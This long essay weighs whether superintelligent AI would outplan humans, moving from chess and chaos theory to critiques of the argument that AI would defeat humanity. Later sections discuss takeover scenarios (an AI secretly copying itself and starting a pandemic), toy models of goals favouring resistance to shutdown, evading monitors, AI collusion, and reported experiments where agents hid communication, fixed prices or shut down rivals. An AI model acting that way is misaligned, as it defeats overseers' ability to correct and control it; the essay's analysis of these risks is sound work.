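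In a footnote, Barak and Edelman say that teams of a human and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. There seems to have been no major tournament for such teams since DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, and Barak and Edelman presume that the human would now add nothing. This is a reason for caution about their argument, which requires business strategy to differ from chess and relies on chaos as the difference.

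### How far ahead anyone can see

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If you measure the starting state with an error of δ₀, the error after time t is roughly

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt)

where λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, sets how fast errors grow. A forecast is useful until its error reaches the largest size you can tolerate, Δ, so it lasts for

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Measuring 1,000 times more precisely divides δ₀ by 1,000, which extends the forecast by only ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ. If 1/λ is one day, that is about a week. Another 1,000-fold improvement adds only about one more week.

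In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) considers a ball that bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between disks is at least 5 cm. Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. They hit the curved edge at slightly different angles, so they leave in directions that differ by at least 2d/R. When they reach the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R apart, which is at least five times the original distance.

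After 12 bounces, the distance has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, so an error the width of an atom has become 2.4 cm. One ball could then hit the centre of a disk that the other misses completely. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from knowing the starting conditions much more accurately, because fixing the ball's position more precisely would make its speed less certain. Someone who could only place the ball to within 1,000 atoms' widths would lose track of it about four bounces sooner. A superintelligence could therefore predict pinball only a few bounces further than a person could.

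Barak and Edelman expect errors in business forecasts to grow with time until a simple rule of thumb does as well as the most sophisticated model, and extra intelligence stops helping. Similarly, detailed weather simulations are much better than historical averages for the first few days, then gradually lose their advantage. Barak and Edelman don't claim that business is chaotic in the strict mathematical sense.

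Even the limit on weather forecasting, which researchers have long put at about two weeks, may be less firm than it seemed. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, took forecasts for 2020 by GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, and searched for the starting conditions that would have made them most accurate. The average error at ten days fell by 86 per cent, and the forecasts remained useful beyond 30 days. When another model used the same starting conditions, its error fell by only 21 per cent at best, so some of the adjustments probably made up for faults in GraphCast. It is still unknown whether anyone can find such conditions before the weather happens.

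Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, objected to the use of chaos theory in a comment on Barak and Edelman's essay. Information about a chaotic system's starting state disappears if the system can only move within fixed bounds. But wealth and technology have grown for a long time without reaching such a bound, so some plans that rely on them may succeed far into the future. Barak replied that a simple model best captures the predictable part of such a trend, and the rest is noise. If he is right, the human chief executive can use the simple model too. However, AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) points out that finding the right rule of thumb and knowing how to use it are themselves difficult. It judges that chaos reduces the advantage of intelligence, but not to near zero.

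### The intelligence of Swedish chief executives

For evidence about people, Barak and Edelman use Swedish data from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017). The Swedish army used to test nearly all young men. Its cognitive test was scored from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.

| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Annual earnings (kronor) |
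|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802,000 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530,000 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640,000 |

The heads of large companies score lower than doctors on cognitive tests but earn three times as much. If processing information quickly were what mattered most in leading a company or a country, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers.

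*Are CEOs born leaders?*, a larger study by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, confirms the basic pattern in 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom had been chief executives. The median head of a large company was in the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability. Psychologists' interview ratings of traits such as persistence and emotional stability predicted who became a chief executive better than cognitive ability did.

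The same study gives less support to the idea of diminishing returns. Cognitive ability, interview score and height each had a nearly linear relationship with a chief executive's pay and company size, although they explained little of the variation in either. If extra intelligence stopped being useful to leaders above some level, we would expect the relationship with cognitive ability to flatten there.

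Selection can also produce the pattern in the table without any diminishing returns to intelligence. As a commenter on the essay pointed out, if several qualities matter in a leader, choosing people partly for the others lowers their average intelligence. Suppose nine unrelated qualities, including intelligence, count equally, and a chief executive is 3 standard deviations above average overall. They will typically be only 3/√9, or 1, standard deviation above average in each quality. That is close to the 0.85 in the Swedish data, even though more intelligence in this example always helps as much as more of any other quality. Knüpfer and his colleagues suggest another explanation, reported by Science Norway: many of the smartest people may not want the job.

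The data also can't separate very able people from exceptional ones, because the highest score on the test covers about the top 4 per cent of men, and they include no evidence about abilities beyond the human range. Edelman conceded in the comments that the point about chief executives "might be the weakest in the article". He added that even if smarter leaders did better, a human with good AI advisers might gain the same benefit.

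### What has changed since 2022

Some of the essay's statements about AI training are out of date. Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had achieved very little outside games and other simple settings, and that the most exciting advances had come from other methods. Developers now widely use reinforcement learning to train language models to complete tasks. Barak and Edelman also wrote that AI could not yet replace software engineers, four years before Claude rewrote Bun.

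Their mathematical argument about long tasks was sound, but the obstacle has turned out smaller than it looked. If each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end, an agent that is rewarded only after H steps will reach the reward with probability (1 − p)^H. With p at 5 per cent and 100 steps, it succeeds in about 0.6 per cent of attempts, so it has very little to learn from. But a language model has learned a great deal from text before this training begins. If that lowers p to 0.5 per cent, it succeeds in about 61 per cent of attempts. Developers can also reward progress along the way, for instance whenever a program passes another test.

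In the comments, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo offered to bet on whether AI systems in 2026 would work mostly on their own for long periods. Barak answered that such a system would make progress in small steps that people could understand, as a self-driving car crosses America by getting from one point to the next. The Bun rewrite supports both of them, because the agents worked for days but went file by file and test by test.

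The essay's main prediction about training also still looks reasonable. Developers can let a model attempt the same programming task thousands of times, but nobody can repeat the same ten years of running a real company. From a simulated company, like the vending machine business, a model can learn only what the designers knew to put in. METR found that models remain weaker on work that needs judgement, as Barak and Edelman would have expected.

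### Steering without predicting

The main reply to the argument from chaos is that an agent can often control a system without predicting it. Heninger's own example, pinball, shows this. Good players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that return it to them, so it spends little time bouncing unpredictably between the disks. A reviewer of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* quotes the writer Gwern, who says professionals can go for days without losing a ball.

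Suppose that an aircraft is flying through turbulence, that any deviation from its course doubles every minute, and that unpredictable gusts add up to 1 metre more each minute. (Real aircraft are more stable than this.) If the aircraft starts on course and the pilot does nothing, it could be 1,023 metres off after ten minutes. If the pilot instead checks the instruments every minute and returns to within 1 metre of the course, the deviation never exceeds 3 metres, however long the flight lasts. If the pilot checks only every five minutes, the deviation could reach 63 metres. A passenger can therefore predict that the aircraft will arrive, even though nobody on board can predict where the gusts will push it next.

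Control theory makes the comparison exact for some systems. If errors in a linear system grow by a factor of *a* at each step, a controller needs at least log₂ *a* bits of information per step to keep the system stable. *Network entropy and data rates required for networked control* (2014) describes this standard result, and *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer* (2020) proves a related theorem for chaotic systems.

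In Heninger's pinball, errors grow fivefold with each bounce, so the minimum can be roughly estimated at 2.3 bits per bounce. Predicting 100 bounces would take about 232 bits of information about the starting position, and measuring it to the width of an atom provides only about 28. But someone who could nudge the ball after every bounce would need only about 2.3 bits each time and could keep controlling it indefinitely.

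Speed can also make up for poor prediction. A commenter on Heninger's post gives the example of the plasma in a fusion reactor, which is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds if fast, fairly simple control systems didn't hold it in place. An agent can sometimes remove the chaos altogether. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* mentions the double pendulum, which swings unpredictably but stays upright when vibrated fast enough. An agent can also choose a plan that doesn't depend on the unpredictable part, as an airline does when it carries spare fuel.

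In economics, *Prediction* (Millner and Heyen, 2021) similarly finds that short-run forecasts can partly replace long-run ones when people can adjust their decisions over time. A retailer that can reorder every week has little need for next year's sales figures. Short-run forecasts are a weaker substitute for decisions that are expensive to undo, such as where to build a factory.

A controller has to stay in contact with the system it is steering, because its influence fades once it stops making corrections. Other people may also be steering the same system. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's *Superintelligence is not omniscience* points out that they can cancel an agent's influence with much less intelligence than the agent has, if they can observe and respond faster. They can also make some of their choices at random so that the agent can't anticipate them.

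These limits rule out some of the stranger stories about superintelligence. In one that AI Impacts describes, an AI says something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet, starting a chain of events that ends in factories that can kill everyone. No agent could predict such a chain, and the AI in this story would have no chance to correct it. But an AI chief executive that read every sales report within seconds and revised its plans every hour would not depend on such long chains. Chaos is therefore a good argument against the inscrutable strategist in Barak and Edelman's thought experiment, but a much weaker one against an AI that reacts faster.

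### Whether the human still adds something

The human chief executive's advisers could read the same reports in the same few seconds. The two firms would then differ in how long the human takes to decide and how good the human's decisions are compared with the AI's. A human who approves every price change will slow the firm down, while delegating most decisions to AI will make the firm increasingly resemble its competitor. Another commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay asked how easily a human with an AI adviser ends up as a mere attachment to the AI.

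How much the human-led firm loses depends largely on whether good strategies can be explained. Barak and Edelman are optimistic, because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, but undergraduates now learn it in a few terms. A board that insists on explanations will rarely miss a good strategy if most can be explained once found, but it will miss a lot of them if many are like the queen sacrifice.

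The human-led firm might also gain people's trust more easily. Barak points out that voters tend to choose leaders who seem to share their interests, rather than the most intelligent candidates, and the same may be true of investors and customers. This advantage could disappear if AI-run firms built a long record of success.

The experiments with AI shopkeepers don't show whether an AI chief executive would outplan a human one, because the agents didn't compete against a person advised by the same AI. For now, it is much easier to predict that an AI-led firm and a human-led firm would both use AI engineers than which firm would win.

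### Knowledge, luck and forecasting

Other sceptics accept that machines will far outperform people at chess but give different reasons why that won't carry over to the rest of life. In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (2023), the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that chess is unusual because its rules are simple and the players can see the whole position, so a program can always improve by calculating more. Most other problems require knowledge, and much of that has to come from slow physical experiments, such as Thomas Edison's tests of 1,600 materials for a light bulb filament. Lee also thinks that knowledge of one field is little help in another, so he expects many specialised AIs owned by the companies that have the relevant knowledge.

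Lee put this to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the danger widely known. Bostrom agreed that the need for experiments was an obstacle, but thought a smarter designer would need fewer of them. If one design works only when certain quantities are exactly right, the designer can look for another that tolerates errors. Lego bricks, for example, click into place without anyone measuring them. A plan that works in any weather uses the same idea. Lee doubted that this would save much work, because he thought a good idea was only a small part of inventing something.

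A reader also objected that computers had already mastered games with hidden information. AlphaStar, another DeepMind program, became better than almost all human players at StarCraft, a war game that hides most of what opponents are doing. Lee's point about experiments is stronger than his point about hidden information. He also expected AI to level off near human performance on many tasks once it had learned what people know, just as a physics student gains little from reading 200 textbooks instead of 20. But AlphaZero surpassed human chess players without studying their games, because it could discover new things by experimenting. Lee's limit therefore applies mainly where experiments are slow or expensive.

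The neuroscientist Erik Hoel emphasises luck and starting position in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*. Even a weak chess player could beat a superintelligence that had only its king and pawns. Hoel guesses that a great human StarCraft player could usually win with a 30-second head start. He also imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent must defeat every nation on Earth, and asks how the agent could win if it can't even predict next week's weather.

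titotal's experiments support Hoel's claim that a large enough handicap beats any amount of skill, although the Leela bots showed how easily one can underestimate the handicap needed. His question about the weather is less convincing, since armies and airlines have always operated without knowing it. One of his readers also noted that an AI need not begin with nothing, because people might gradually hand decisions over to it. An AI chief executive would be an example, since it would start with a company's money, staff and reputation.

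In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the narrower claim that people already perform close to the best possible level in some fields, because the remaining errors come from chance. They include forecasting political events and persuading people to act against their own interests among these fields, and predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at either. The prediction about forecasting can be tested by comparing the forecasts of AI systems and experienced teams on the same questions.

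If this argument about forecasting is right, an AI would have little advantage in predicting who will win an election. It might still be much better than a human at running a campaign, where it could respond to every poll and change its message daily.

Persuasion allows similar adjustments. AI Impacts accepts that people might be controllable even if nobody can predict them. Barak and Edelman doubt that greater intelligence helps much with persuasion, and give the example of trying to talk a dog out of a bone. A commenter replied that a person is still much better at this than another dog would be, because the person can offer the dog something it wants more.

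## From chess to the forecast that AI would defeat humanity

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply outcome prediction to a conflict between an AI and all of humanity. They forecast that a superintelligent AI made with anything like today's methods would kill every person on Earth. They don't claim to know when somebody will build it or exactly how it would win, but they are confident about the result, which AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) calls the one "easy call" in the subject.

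The argument, which Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reviews for the publication Lawfare, has roughly seven steps:

1. Companies will eventually build a superintelligence, meaning an AI smarter than humanity collectively. Some are openly trying to, and no law of physics prevents it.
2. Developers grow such a system instead of designing it. They adjust billions of numbers until it does well in training, and nobody can read its goals from those numbers.
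3. Training a system to succeed also makes it behave as if it wants things.
4. What it wants will differ from what its developers intended, in ways they can't foresee. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, and people ended up craving ice cream.
5. It will want resources that people need, and will have little reason to keep people around.
6. It will win the resulting conflict.
7. Developers will have no second attempt, because their first serious failure with an AI this powerful would kill them.

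Chess comes in at the third and sixth steps. In the third, it illustrates what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by "wanting". They say Stockfish "wants" to win, meaning only that it defends its pieces, lays traps and wins. In the sixth, it serves as a comparison. People lose to Stockfish at chess, so they would lose to an AI that was better than them at nearly everything. That step needs evidence from outside chess. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that computer chips switch much faster than neurons fire, that an AI could copy itself in minutes, and that it might discover technology nobody has thought of. They also compare a conflict between humans and such an AI to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army.

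Chess does prove the narrower point that you can expect to lose without knowing how. That matters because some sceptics ask to see the route to disaster. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, for instance, urges people to examine "the actual pathways to catastrophic outcomes". But an amateur who expects to lose to Stockfish can rely on the results of countless earlier games, while nobody has any results from wars between humanity and a superintelligence. Without such results, examining possible routes is one of the few ways to check whether the AI could win from its position.

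The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* reduces the book's explicit case to three premises: a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this will fail. The comparison with Stockfish supports only the first premise, because anyone who plays Stockfish already knows there will be a game and what the opponent is trying to do.

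### Forecasting a conflict without knowing the goal

The fourth step of the argument seems to undermine the forecast. Predicting an outcome starts with knowing the agent's goal, but Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's goals would be strange and unforeseeable.

They get around this by appealing to instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and their goals, and acquire resources, unless their developers took care to prevent it. Nick Bostrom developed the claim in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and then in *Superintelligence*, combining it with the view that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any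 final goal. If both claims are right, a forecaster can predict what an AI will try to get without knowing its final goal.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives an example of how the conflict would arise. One person wants everything to be red, and another wants everything to be a cube. Their goals are compatible, since everything could be a red cube. But if both projects need energy and there isn't enough to go around, the two people become rivals.

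Yudkowsky and Soares also use the example of chess, where any successful program protects its queen because the queen helps it win. This shows that knowing a goal can let us predict a means to it, but not that different goals lead to the same means. A program trying to lose as quickly as possible would give its queen away. Whether most goals would make an AI want resources depends on which goals are possible and what the AI would have to give up to get the resources.

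### When more options attract most goals

Suppose an agent can either let its operators switch it off, which leads to outcome S, or resist and choose between outcomes A, B and C. We don't know its goal, so we give each of the four outcomes a random value between 0 and 1. The agent resists unless S has the highest value. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest value, so 75 per cent of goals favour resisting. If resisting gave the agent 99 outcomes to choose from, 99 per cent of goals would favour it.

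Now suppose that resisting works with probability p, and that a failed attempt is worth 0 to the agent. The agent resists only if p times the best of A, B and C is greater than S. The highest of three random numbers between 0 and 1 is 0.75 on average, and the probability that S is below any given number between 0 and 1 equals that number. The share of goals for which the agent resists is therefore 0.75p, or 37.5 per cent if the attempt has an even chance of success.

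| Assumption | Goals that favour resisting |
|---|---|
| Resisting always works, three outcomes to choose from | 75% |
| Resisting always works, but chance picks one of the three | 50% |
| Resisting works half the time, three outcomes | 37.5% |
| Resisting works half the time, 99 outcomes | 49.5% |
| Resisting always works, but training makes S the favourite of nine agents in ten | 10% |

At even odds, no number of extra outcomes would make most goals favour resisting. The share is again 37.5 per cent if the agent has to wait so long for A, B or C that it values them half as much, because the calculation is the same. The second row shows that extra possibilities attract an agent only if it can choose between them.

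Alexander Turner and colleagues proved much more general versions of the first row in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their theorems concern an agent that can observe the whole state of a finite environment and always takes the best actions for its goal. The environment must also be symmetric in the sense that the larger set of possible futures contains a copy of the smaller one. If you reshuffle any goal's values among the outcomes in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting goals will favour the larger set as the smaller one. For long-run outcomes, the agent must also care about the distant future almost as much as the present.

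Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the results to many agents that don't choose perfectly. But the theorems are based on counting possible goals, which doesn't show which ones training will produce. The CoinRun agent's goal, for example, was wrong but far from random.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also imagined an agent with randomly chosen desires and asked which choices it would tend to favour. He found that it would tend to leave less to chance, keep its present desires, and keep more choices open for later. He found no such tendency for the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the results give only weak support to Bostrom's forecast of catastrophe.

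Christian Tarsney (2025) is somewhat more sympathetic in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* He sees some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it helps much with prediction. Often we can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what it wants. For example, an AI choosing between a large sum of money and a government's trust might gain more power from either, depending on its plans. Tarsney thinks the claim is more useful for predicting what an agent will do if it has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

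That fits the small example, where most goals favour resisting only if it is likely to work. It also means that forecasting conflict depends partly on forecasting who would win. If an AI would probably lose, many goals give it good reason to cooperate.

Grace makes a similar point about human goals. She wants romance, and taking over the universe would probably help, but it is so difficult and expensive that the idea isn't worth considering. AI systems might find a takeover easier, but someone still has to show that it would be easy enough to be their best plan. Grace imagines superintelligent systems that increase Amazon's market share so successfully that people worry about how much they buy, but that never find murder to be the best way to sell more.

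The argument is also weaker if an AI's goals are short-term. Grace points out that someone who cares most about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in playing better chess. Similarly, an AI whose goals end with each task would have little use for a plan that takes years. Nobody knows whether training will produce short-term goals, but companies have a limited incentive to train for very distant ones, since people rarely plan a hundred years ahead.

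### Staying hidden

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the conflict with a story about an AI called Sable. Sable secretly copies itself to unmonitored computers, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It then improves itself until it can build microscopic factories that reproduce themselves.

Kraus notices that people could have stopped Sable at every obstacle it gets past. Its developers could have taken more notice when it began thinking in a language they couldn't interpret, or more carefully guarded the file that contained it. The laboratories could have tightened their security. Kraus also finds it implausible that people would use an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, without serious safety testing, or that nobody would suspect AI of causing the plague.

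If a takeover needs 20 steps and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing the AI, its chance of staying hidden throughout is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. A more capable AI would lower the risk at each step, and people might discover the plan too late to stop it. But until it can win openly, the AI has to avoid fatal mistakes just as its developers do, and the seventh step of the book's argument includes this constraint only for the developers.

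Kraus suggests using cheap, fast language models to watch more capable ones for signs of a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* on the book's website, that a monitor has to be clever enough to recognise the other AI's tricks but not so clever that it might betray people itself. They also doubt that people would know what to do after catching an AI cheating. A monitor could still be useful, because recognising a stolen file may take much less ability than planning the theft.

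### Starting with less

Understanding AI's review, *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, argues that chess is a poor model for a takeover. Chess has simple rules and a board both players can see in full. It also gives them equal pieces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. A rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies have. In odds chess, a much stronger player can lose if the handicap is large enough, but nobody knows how large a disadvantage in factories or armies would equal a missing queen.

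The reviewer also notes that Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing, scientists who helped the Allies win the Second World War, were probably cleverer than Roosevelt and Churchill, but neither gained much political power from it. Building an atomic bomb took enormous resources as well as ideas, and political leaders controlled the resources. Grace adds that the Manhattan Project still needed about 100,000 people for several years, even with the renowned mathematician John von Neumann working on it. She concludes that we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat smarter than one person to do what a whole society can.

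Both examples concern a few exceptional people, but software can be copied. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs no smarter than humans could still win if their numbers and resources rivalled human civilisation's. Grace accepts that total capability matters. She thinks a set of systems slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but a set as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could.

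A forum essay, *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, argues that an AI only has to make slightly but consistently better decisions than people. Its example is a hypothetical video game in which every 1,500-point advantage in rating triples a player's odds of winning. A gap of 12,000 points then gives odds of 3^8, or 6,561 to 1.

Small advantages add up over many contests. Suppose an AI has a 55 per cent chance of winning each of a series of equal, independent contests. It will win most of 101 contests about 84 per cent of the time, and most of 1,001 about 99.9 per cent of the time. If people start 100 wins ahead, the AI's chance of overtaking them within 1,001 contests falls to about half, but over 10,001 contests the same head start makes almost no difference.

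In this model, a fixed advantage in resources only delays the stronger side's victory. In reality, people could use the delay to increase their lead or switch the AI off, and an early defeat might leave the AI unable to continue. A persistent advantage in skill therefore predicts the winner only if the contest lasts long enough.

The two sides also disagree about how quickly intelligence could produce new resources. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. Understanding AI's reviewer sees a tension between this guess and the book's early chapters, which say that some systems, including AI models and evolution, are too complex for anyone to predict in detail, however clever. If living things are also that complex, an AI would have to learn about them through slow experiments.

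Kraus reports the counterargument that a superintelligence would use advanced simulations, learn more from existing data, use its first experiments to build faster laboratories, and design its technology to work despite the remaining uncertainty. Kraus agrees that these methods could greatly speed up research, but doubts that they would make self-replicating factories easy, especially for an AI only moderately better than people. One reader of the Understanding AI review suggests that the AI might need 100 gigawatts of extra power, and could then spend a decade getting permission to build the power stations.

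It is also unclear whether chess is unusual or an early example. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* predicts that AI will become far better than people at most things, with forecasting as an exception, and treats chess, mathematics and programming as early warnings. Progress in programming gives that view some support, but it doesn't show that skill alone can replace control of physical resources.

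### Advice from the second-best AI

A person playing against a chess program can get about an even chance by running another copy of the program and following its advice, as Understanding AI's reviewer points out. The reviewer expects rival companies to match the first superhuman AI within months, and developers to be able to give copies of a model different goals. If so, the important comparison is between the best AI and humans advised by the second-best one.

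Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AIs capable enough to matter would probably collude. They imagine a city of sociopaths nominally governed by a few children. At first the sociopaths belong to rival factions, and the children reward anyone who informs on a plot. This works only until the sociopaths realise they can take the rewards for themselves. AIs would have even more reason to cooperate with one another if people were close to building a superintelligence that served human interests, because the AIs would lose their last chance to take control once it was built.

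The chess analogy assumes that none of the AIs is on our side. Kraus answers that alignment may be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares think, and that it needn't be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. If even one capable system reliably reported the others, a conspiracy would be much harder to keep secret.

Current models provide evidence for both views. Breakthrough Journal mentions an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face in which agents communicated secretly through message boards. Models have also agreed to fix prices in the vending machine competition, but Claude Opus 5 broke its agreements and came out ahead. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* describes another experiment, in which several Claude agents competed for resources in a shared workspace and Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent. So rival AIs don't always cooperate, but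 these agents were competing for small rewards that they couldn't all have. We can't infer from these experiments what much more capable agents would do if cooperating could give them control of everything.

### How long the rivals would have

An AI that waits before acting may become stronger, but so may its rivals, and people may discover it. If it acts early, it may be too weak to win. The speed of progress affects both choices.

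Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sharp break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first one that could kill everyone. They argue that methods tested on the weaker systems may fail on the stronger one, as a spacecraft tested only on Earth may fail near Mars. Kraus thinks they don't explain why the break should be so sharp. If abilities grow gradually, developers could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safer.

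Recent evidence suggests faster progress, but not necessarily a sudden jump. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that progress there, measured by well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR expects that AI systems produced by this kind of feedback loop could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict".

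If progress doubles in speed everywhere, a rival's six-month lag means as large a gap in ability as a one-year lag used to. The argument in *Understanding AI* that competitors will catch up within months is therefore less reassuring than it was in 2025. But the size of the speed-up is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

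A feedback loop can also be slow. Grace notes that technology has long helped improve technology without causing an explosion, so a forecast of sudden superintelligence needs evidence that the loop exists and is fast.

### How much coherence a takeover needs

A secret takeover would be a very long task. The AI would have to follow one plan for months or years, hide it, and recover from setbacks without losing track of the goal. If the hot mess findings extend to much more capable systems, many attempts would fail.

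Grace adds that an AI can be useful without looking for every possible route to a goal. She imagines one made only of rules such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north", which could reliably tidy a house but would have no tendency to seek power. More sophisticated systems could forecast markets and make strategic plans for Walmart as a good manager would, without considering whether to manipulate everyone's brains. Such systems are also easier to trust, so companies may prefer them to agents that pursue a goal by any available means.

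But an AI could be incoherent in some situations and still win. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* argues that an AI doesn't have to beat people at every task to take over, just as Stockfish beats everyone despite misjudging fortresses. The comparison works if people can't exploit the AI's weaknesses. People would have much more freedom to look for those weaknesses than a chess player does, and KataGo's losses show that one exploitable weakness can do a lot of damage.

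A different reply is that people could lose control without any AI planning a takeover. Suppose thousands of capable AI systems each run a business for ordinary profit and compete for land, electricity and political influence. They don't need to cooperate, have strange goals, or keep any goal for longer than their own projects take. If AI-run firms regularly outbid everyone else, people could gradually lose most of their influence.

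Grace replies that the profits from AI work would normally go to the systems' owners, and the AIs might have no right to hold property or vote. She also compares AIs with corporations, which already pursue goals that differ from most people's and do things no individual could. Corporations cause serious problems, but people have kept them more or less under control. The comparison is less reassuring if AI replaces corporate staff, because corporations currently depend on people who can refuse to cooperate.

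Gradual displacement therefore requires much less coherence than a secret takeover, but it is a different forecast, because people would have longer to notice it and change the rules, and losing influence doesn't by itself mean that everyone dies. Evidence that AI could outcompete people at many separate projects would support the book's sixth step but wouldn't establish the claim in its title.

### Low risk because of limited abilities

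Yudkowsky and Soares are not worried about existing AI systems, so evidence that current models are safe doesn't refute their forecast, though it matters why those models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that the company used internally. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that conflicts with what people intend, as low. According to ITmedia, Anthropic had rated it "very low" in February.

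In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that judgement for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about its models as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

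The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. The review's conclusion gives a reason to expect that these models would fail at a takeover, whatever their goals. That reason will weaken as models become more capable, and safeguards or better evidence about their goals would then be needed to replace it. Anthropic lists as a limitation that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

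In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026) considered the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. METR had access to much more private information for this review. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had chosen as an early warning.
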